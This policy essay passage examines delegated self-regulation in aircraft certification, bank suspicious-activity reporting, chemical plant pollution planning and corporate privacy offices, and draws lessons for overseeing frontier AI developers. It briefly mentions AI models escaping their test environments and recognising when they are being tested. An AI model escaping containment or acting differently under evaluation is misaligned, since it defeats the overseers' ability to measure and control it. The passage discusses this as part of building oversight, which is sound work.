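In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act made it illegal for a manufacturer to unduly pressure its representatives or give them duties that conflict with certification. AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”* reports that supervisors who do so can face civil penalties and that FAA advisors must communicate with the representatives throughout the process. Manufacturers must also disclose how automated flight systems work and how they can fail.

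The Act also stopped the FAA from rewarding its employees for meeting certification deadlines. It repealed parts of a 2018 law that had required the agency to make full use of delegation, and it authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep technical experts.

The FAA has since tried a promising way of deciding how far to trust a company. It must approve every finished plane before delivery, as well as each design. It had let Boeing do these final approvals, but took the job back for the MAX in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and government inspectors alternated weeks. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that the two sides made similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA returned the whole job to Boeing.

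Comparing Boeing's inspection results with the FAA's was a better basis for trust than reviewing Boeing's procedures. The comparison had limits, since the two sides checked different planes and Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing their results with its own. It also tested only whether inspectors would notice a fault in a finished plane, not whether a Boeing engineer would now challenge a dangerous design, which is where the system failed on the MAX.

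### Banks that report too much

American banks police their customers. Since 1996 they have had to file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) whenever a transaction looks like money laundering. A separate rule already made them report cash transactions above $10,000, but criminals avoided it by splitting their deposits. The government therefore left "suspicious" vague so that criminals couldn't learn the limit and banks would have to keep looking for new tricks.

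Banks responded by filing more and more reports. An analysis in Financier Worldwide found that filings had grown nearly five-fold since 2002. Regulators had imposed $5.2 billion in penalties since that year, 80 per cent of it from 2012 onwards. FinCEN counted about 4.6 million filings in fiscal year 2023.

These reports as a whole are clearly useful to investigators, but nobody knows exactly how many individual reports are, and most may not be. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, asked its members how often law enforcement followed up a report with them, and the median answer was 4 per cent. That figure understates their value, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that about 72 per cent of staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used these or related reports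 in investigations.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, explains how heavy fines can make the reports worse. The bank watches a transaction and gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. It then decides whether to file. If it doesn't file and the government later prosecutes the transaction, the bank pays a fine, but it pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. In a simplified version of the model, the bank files a report if

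b × q × F > r

where b is the probability, given the signal, that the transaction is laundering, q is the chance that the government uncovers laundering the bank did not report, F is the fine and r is the cost of filing.

Suppose that 100 of a bank's 10,000 transactions are laundering, and that its signal for detecting them is right 90 per cent of the time. The bank will flag 90 laundering transactions and 990 legitimate ones, so about one flagged transaction in 12 is laundering. Only ten of the other 8,920 are. If a report costs $50 to file and the government uncovers a tenth of unreported laundering, the bank will report the flagged transactions once the fine exceeds $6,000. Once the fine exceeds about $446,000, the bank will report all the others too. Investigators then receive 10,000 reports, of which one in 100 concerns laundering, and can't tell from them which transactions the bank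 found suspicious.

Takáts therefore recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which gives them a reason not to file. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder. That already makes a bank more afraid of missing something, and a higher fine would push it to report everything.

The American evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. Fines and reports both rose in the decade before Takáts wrote, particularly after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell and estimates of the amount laundered stayed stable. Prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons, such as a shift of investigators to terrorism. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2024), in *Dirty Money*, give another explanation for high numbers of reports. They find that banks under more pressure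 to make profits adopt laxer reporting policies, which attracts criminal customers and leads to more suspicious activity. Places with more competition between banks have more reports. If they are right, lowering fines could make some banks even laxer.

Regulators still penalize financial firms only for failing to report suspicious activity. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for failing to improve its monitoring and reporting system, according to FDD's *Treasury Penalizes Anti-Money Laundering Failure After Weak Enforcement* (2026).

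The same could happen to AI developers' reports about dangerous users if a law punished only missed warnings. The risk is much smaller for reports about a developer's own models. There would be far fewer of these reports, and they could include the logs, whereas a bank can't fit everything it knows about a customer into a short form.

### Two experiments with chemical plants

By the 1990s, 14 American states, including Massachusetts, had laws requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic pollution. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out their plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Bennear compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, about 31,000 in total. The data came from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which factories must report their releases of listed chemicals. Because the states adopted their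 laws at different times, Bennear could look at how each factory's releases changed once a law applied to it.

Plants under the planning laws cut their releases by almost 30 per cent more than comparable plants without them. They were also more likely to change their production to create less waste. The difference lasted for about six years after a state adopted its law and then disappeared.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox had reached a much less encouraging result in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of Responsible Care. The American chemical industry's main association started this programme after a gas leak at a plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The association's members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours. King and Lenox used the same federal pollution data, for 1987 to 1996, and found that members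 polluted more than other companies in their sectors and, after the programme began, improved more slowly than non-members.

Both schemes asked companies to manage their pollution better and let them choose how. The main difference was that the planning laws were compulsory for the plants they covered, and the state could punish a plant that made no plan. A chemical company could join Responsible Care and share in the better reputation it brought without changing its factories. In the years King and Lenox studied, the association did not send outside inspectors or expel members that ignored the codes. The programme was therefore most attractive to companies with a bad reputation to repair, and it gave them little reason to change.

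The planning laws also had an easier task than it might seem, because some ways of cutting pollution save money on materials and waste disposal. These are the neglected improvements that Coglianese and Lazer described, and they may explain why the effect ended. Once a plant has made them, further plans will mostly list changes that cost more than they save.

Neither study is conclusive. Plants report their own releases, and they can drop out of the inventory by keeping their use of a chemical just below the reporting threshold. Bennear later warned that this accounted for some of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. Companies also chose whether to join Responsible Care, so members may have differed from non-members in ways that the data don't show. But both studies rely on the same inventory, so its weaknesses are unlikely to explain why only one found an improvement.

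This suggests that requiring frontier AI developers only to write a safety framework could bring early gains. A developer might discover, for instance, that it has no procedure for revoking a model's access to the company's internal systems. As with the factories, those gains would probably fade once developers had made the easy improvements.

### Privacy officers with power and without it

Laws on personal data have given companies another set of internal enforcers. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers and other specialists in the United States and four European countries for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They found that privacy officers had the most influence in the United States and Germany, where they had access to senior executives and took part in decisions about new products instead of only checking the paperwork at the end.

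The American result was surprising because the United States had no general privacy law. Bamberger and Mulligan thought legal uncertainty helped. The Federal Trade Commission could sue over "unfair or deceptive" practices without having defined them in advance, so executives needed somebody who could predict what would get the company into trouble. State laws also made companies tell customers when their personal data had leaked, so failures that could have stayed hidden became public and expensive. German law required many companies to have a data protection officer and protected that officer's independence.

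Ari Waldman then talked to lower-ranking engineers and product designers for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) and the book *Industry Unbound* (2021). They described privacy mostly as a matter of security or of giving users a notice to accept, and many had little contact with the privacy team. Some companies treated privacy assessments of new products as forms to complete before launch, and bought software to produce the records. Waldman used Edelman's theory to argue that such programmes let companies define compliance for themselves.

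These findings conflict less than they seem to. Bamberger and Mulligan sought out respected leaders in the field, who may have been better than most and had reason to describe their own work favourably. An officer can also have the chief executive's attention without changing what engineers build. Neither side measured whether users' data was safer, and neither interviewed a random sample. Waldman's evidence bears more directly on the product, so it is the better guide to whether a privacy programme has any effect. Bamberger and Mulligan are more useful for explaining why a company would give its privacy officer power. They attribute this largely to a regulator that sues and failures that become public.

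AI developers' safety teams should get the same two kinds of interview. The White House accord envisages a head of safety who reports to the board, but that person may still have no say in whether a training team runs a test properly.

### Conditions that separate success from failure

The cases differ too much to prove a general rule, but delegation worked better where outsiders could measure the result, inspectors could repeat the company's test, the people doing the checks were protected from commercial pressure, and regulators imposed penalties.

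Federal law made plants report their pollution in pounds, which let Bennear find the effect of the planning laws and let King and Lenox find that Responsible Care had failed. Responsible Care's members filed these reports too, so measurement doesn't guarantee improvement. Without measurement, though, a failing scheme can look successful for years. Frontier AI has some useful measures, including how often models escape their test environments and how far they get in a simulated attack, but it has none for the chance of a catastrophe. Aviation officials could compare an estimated death rate with an agreed limit, though only after a crash gave them the information to calculate the rate.

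A company's checks on itself are easier to trust when an inspector can repeat them. The FAA had good evidence for returning final inspections to Boeing because its own staff had been doing the same job in alternate weeks. On MCAS, it had too few engineers and too little information to check Boeing's work. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly partly because engineers repeated their readings. A bank's judgement is harder to check because nobody can later reconstruct what a clerk knew about a customer. The EU's AI Office has the power to repeat a frontier AI developer's tests but few staff who can do it, and SB 53 gives California no such power. Repeating a test is also less informative when the model recognises it as a test.

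**Staff protected from commercial pressure**

Boeing's representatives were legally independent, but their managers controlled their careers and their contact with the FAA. FINRA's inspectors don't work for the brokers they inspect. SB 53 protects some safety employees from retaliation but, unlike the 2020 aviation law, doesn't ban pressuring them beforehand. It also has no equivalent of the FAA advisors who must stay in touch with a manufacturer's representatives. A developer's safety staff therefore depend heavily on their managers to pass bad news to the state.

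Internal checks carried more weight when regulators used real penalties. Responsible Care had no real sanctions, and Boeing's settlement was trivial next to its profits. American privacy officers gained influence partly because the Federal Trade Commission sued companies. Regulators can also push too hard in one direction, as they did with banks, which sent them a flood of weak reports. By early December 2026, neither the EU nor California had fined a frontier AI developer under its AI law.

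These conditions also depend on each other. A regulator that can't measure the result or repeat the test can judge only the company's documents, so it will fine the company for missing documents. Protected employees can partly make up for that, because they know which tests the company skipped. Protecting employees is therefore unusually valuable in frontier AI, where the other checks will take years to build, and a legislature could strengthen that protection without first deciding how to measure the danger.
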